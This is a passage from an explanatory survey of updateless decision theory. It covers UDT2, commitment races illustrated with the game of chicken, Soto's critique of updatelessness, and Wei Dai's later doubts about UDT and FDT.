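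*Open-Minded Updatelessness* collects proposals for a compromise. In a comment on Demski's post, one of the idea's original proponents gave two reasons for an agent to revise her prior: she becomes aware of a possibility she had never considered, or she reflects on the principles for choosing a prior and changes her mind about them. Learning that a coin landed tails is neither, so the open-minded agent still pays Omega the first time.

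Stastny's conclusion is narrower for mathematical facts. Someone who makes a general commitment today has a reason to honour it for digits she doesn't yet know, but there may be no compelling reason to set aside mathematics she already knew when she began.

### UDT2: choosing when to stop thinking

How much mathematics an agent knows depends partly on how long it thinks. Dai saw that this could hurt two UDT agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and agent B has vastly more. While B works out what follows from its options, it is likely to simulate A by accident and learn A's choice. B's own choice then seems to make no difference to A's, so B defects. A can foresee this, so it defects too.

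UDT 1.1 doesn't help, because it chooses how to respond to inputs, and B learned A's move by calculation rather than from an input. In January 2011, Dai proposed UDT2, which he made public in *UDT2 and Against UD+ASSA*. A UDT2 agent chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. At intervals it interrupts its reasoning and compares all the programs it could become at that moment, including one that amounts to thinking for longer.

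In this game both agents could become a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within a time limit. If A becomes K and B finds this out, B can prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time. B therefore becomes K and both cooperate, so learning A's move no longer leads B to defect.

Dai devised two further problems in which the length of the calculation matters as much as its result:

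- A predictor simulates you for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the opaque box only if you have chosen one box by then. You have 10²⁰⁰ steps available. You should stop early, even though thinking is free.
- Omega shows you a million boxes and has put $1 million in every one except the one it predicts you will choose. It had 10¹⁰⁰ steps and some shortcuts, and you have slightly more steps. You should be hard to predict.

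Dai thought UDT2 would solve both, but he never stated it precisely. To cooperate, A and B must both settle on K, or on programs that recognise each other, out of countless similar programs. When he reposted the idea in 2019, Dai wrote that he was "not very happy with it".

### Commitment races

When two agents can predict each other, each may gain by committing first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

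| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| I swerve | 6 each | I get 2, other gets 10 |
| I go straight | I get 10, other gets 2 | −50 each |

A cautious driver might wait to see what the other driver does and then respond. But if the other driver knows this, she goes straight, and the cautious driver has to swerve and gets 2. He would have done better to commit to going straight before she did.

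Suppose he initially thinks there is only a 5% chance that she will go straight. Going straight is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, and swerving is worth 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 2 = 5.8, so he commits to going straight at once. If she starts with the same belief about him, she commits too, and they crash. Further thought would have corrected both priors, but each driver had a reason to avoid it, because a driver who learns that the other has committed will swerve.

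Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), argues that this reflects a basic trade-off. An agent who lets her choice depend on a fact can respond to it well, but others can exploit how she responds. Ignoring the fact makes her harder to exploit, but she may then be acting on a bad guess. Even thinking about the incentives in a game teaches her something about the other player. Soto quotes Demski, who describes two UDT agents in one room as being in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

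An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on everything she had learned. FDT doesn't remove the problem either. It needs a prior from somewhere, and if committing without further thought is the best choice under that prior, an FDT agent commits.

Yudkowsky thought this account misdescribed updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because she responds to information as her earlier self would have wanted, so it can't harm her. Soto agreed that a well-built UDT agent doesn't avoid information, but decides beforehand whether her acts will depend on it. However, the agent makes that decision while she knows little, and she can get it wrong. In chicken, Yudkowsky's agent could look at the other car without giving up her plan, but if her plan is to go straight whatever she sees, she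 will still crash when the other driver goes straight too.

Soto argued against the hope that superintelligent AIs would avoid conflict simply by being updateless. AIs with different priors might commit to incompatible demands, even if each chose correctly given its own prior. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most of them would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness. Agents that stake everything on their priors might also die out, just as gamblers who bet too much of their money at once go broke. But agents that always respond to what they learn might lose most of their resources to exploiters, and Soto did not claim to know which effect is larger.

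The argument assumes that the players can predict each other better than chance. A reader pointed out that an agent can make itself hard to predict by letting a quantum random number decide part of its strategy. That helps an agent who wants to hide its choice, but a driver who wants the other driver to swerve needs her to know that he will go straight.

### Dai's second thoughts

In September 2023, Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He explained that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to deal with anthropic reasoning, counterfactual mugging, Newcomb's problem and cooperation between twins all at once. Nobody knew then how long the remaining problems would stay open. By 2023 he had mostly stopped working on them and turned to how philosophy makes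 progress.

Dai's list of problems with UDT included commitment races, the lack of a good way to set aside mathematical knowledge, and selfishness, which UDT cannot represent although people seem to be selfish. Dai added that selfish values are not stable under reflection, because a selfish person will want different things after she learns who she is. UDT also replaces questions about where one probably is with questions about what one cares about, and Dai did not know where those preferences are supposed to come from. The theory describes agents who can read their own source code. People can't, so it is unclear how they should judge whether somebody else's choice depends on theirs.

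He also still thought his AI-submission case needed an answer. In that game, a lone CDT agent among TDT agents does best, so it has no reason to become more like them. One reader didn't think this was special, since you always benefit when others believe your choice matches theirs and you know it doesn't.

A researcher who works on infra-Bayesian agents was more hopeful. In this approach, each player starts by demanding the best result it could get and slowly lowers its demands until some group of players can secure what its members want. Two players who lower their demands at about the same pace reach an outcome that neither could improve on without hurting the other. In Dai's three-player game, identical agents all cooperate, but if the agents differ enough, two may cooperate while the third defects, or all three may defect.

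The researcher argued that no theory could win every game. Any sensible driver swerves for a rock rolling straight at her, while two drivers who follow the same ideal theory must split the gains evenly. The rock therefore does better against a driver who follows that theory than a second such driver would. Dai answered that a rock is not a decision theory, whereas CDT is, and a CDT agent could ask why it should switch. He was still comfortable calling most of the problems "wide open".

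Dai also has doubts about FDT. In a comment on Stastny's post, he explained that he had declined to co-author the FDT paper because signing it would have implied that he endorsed FDT as the best current theory or the main basis for further research. He objected to FDT's use of logical counterfactuals, which he thought might be unnecessary if an agent can condition on its own output instead.
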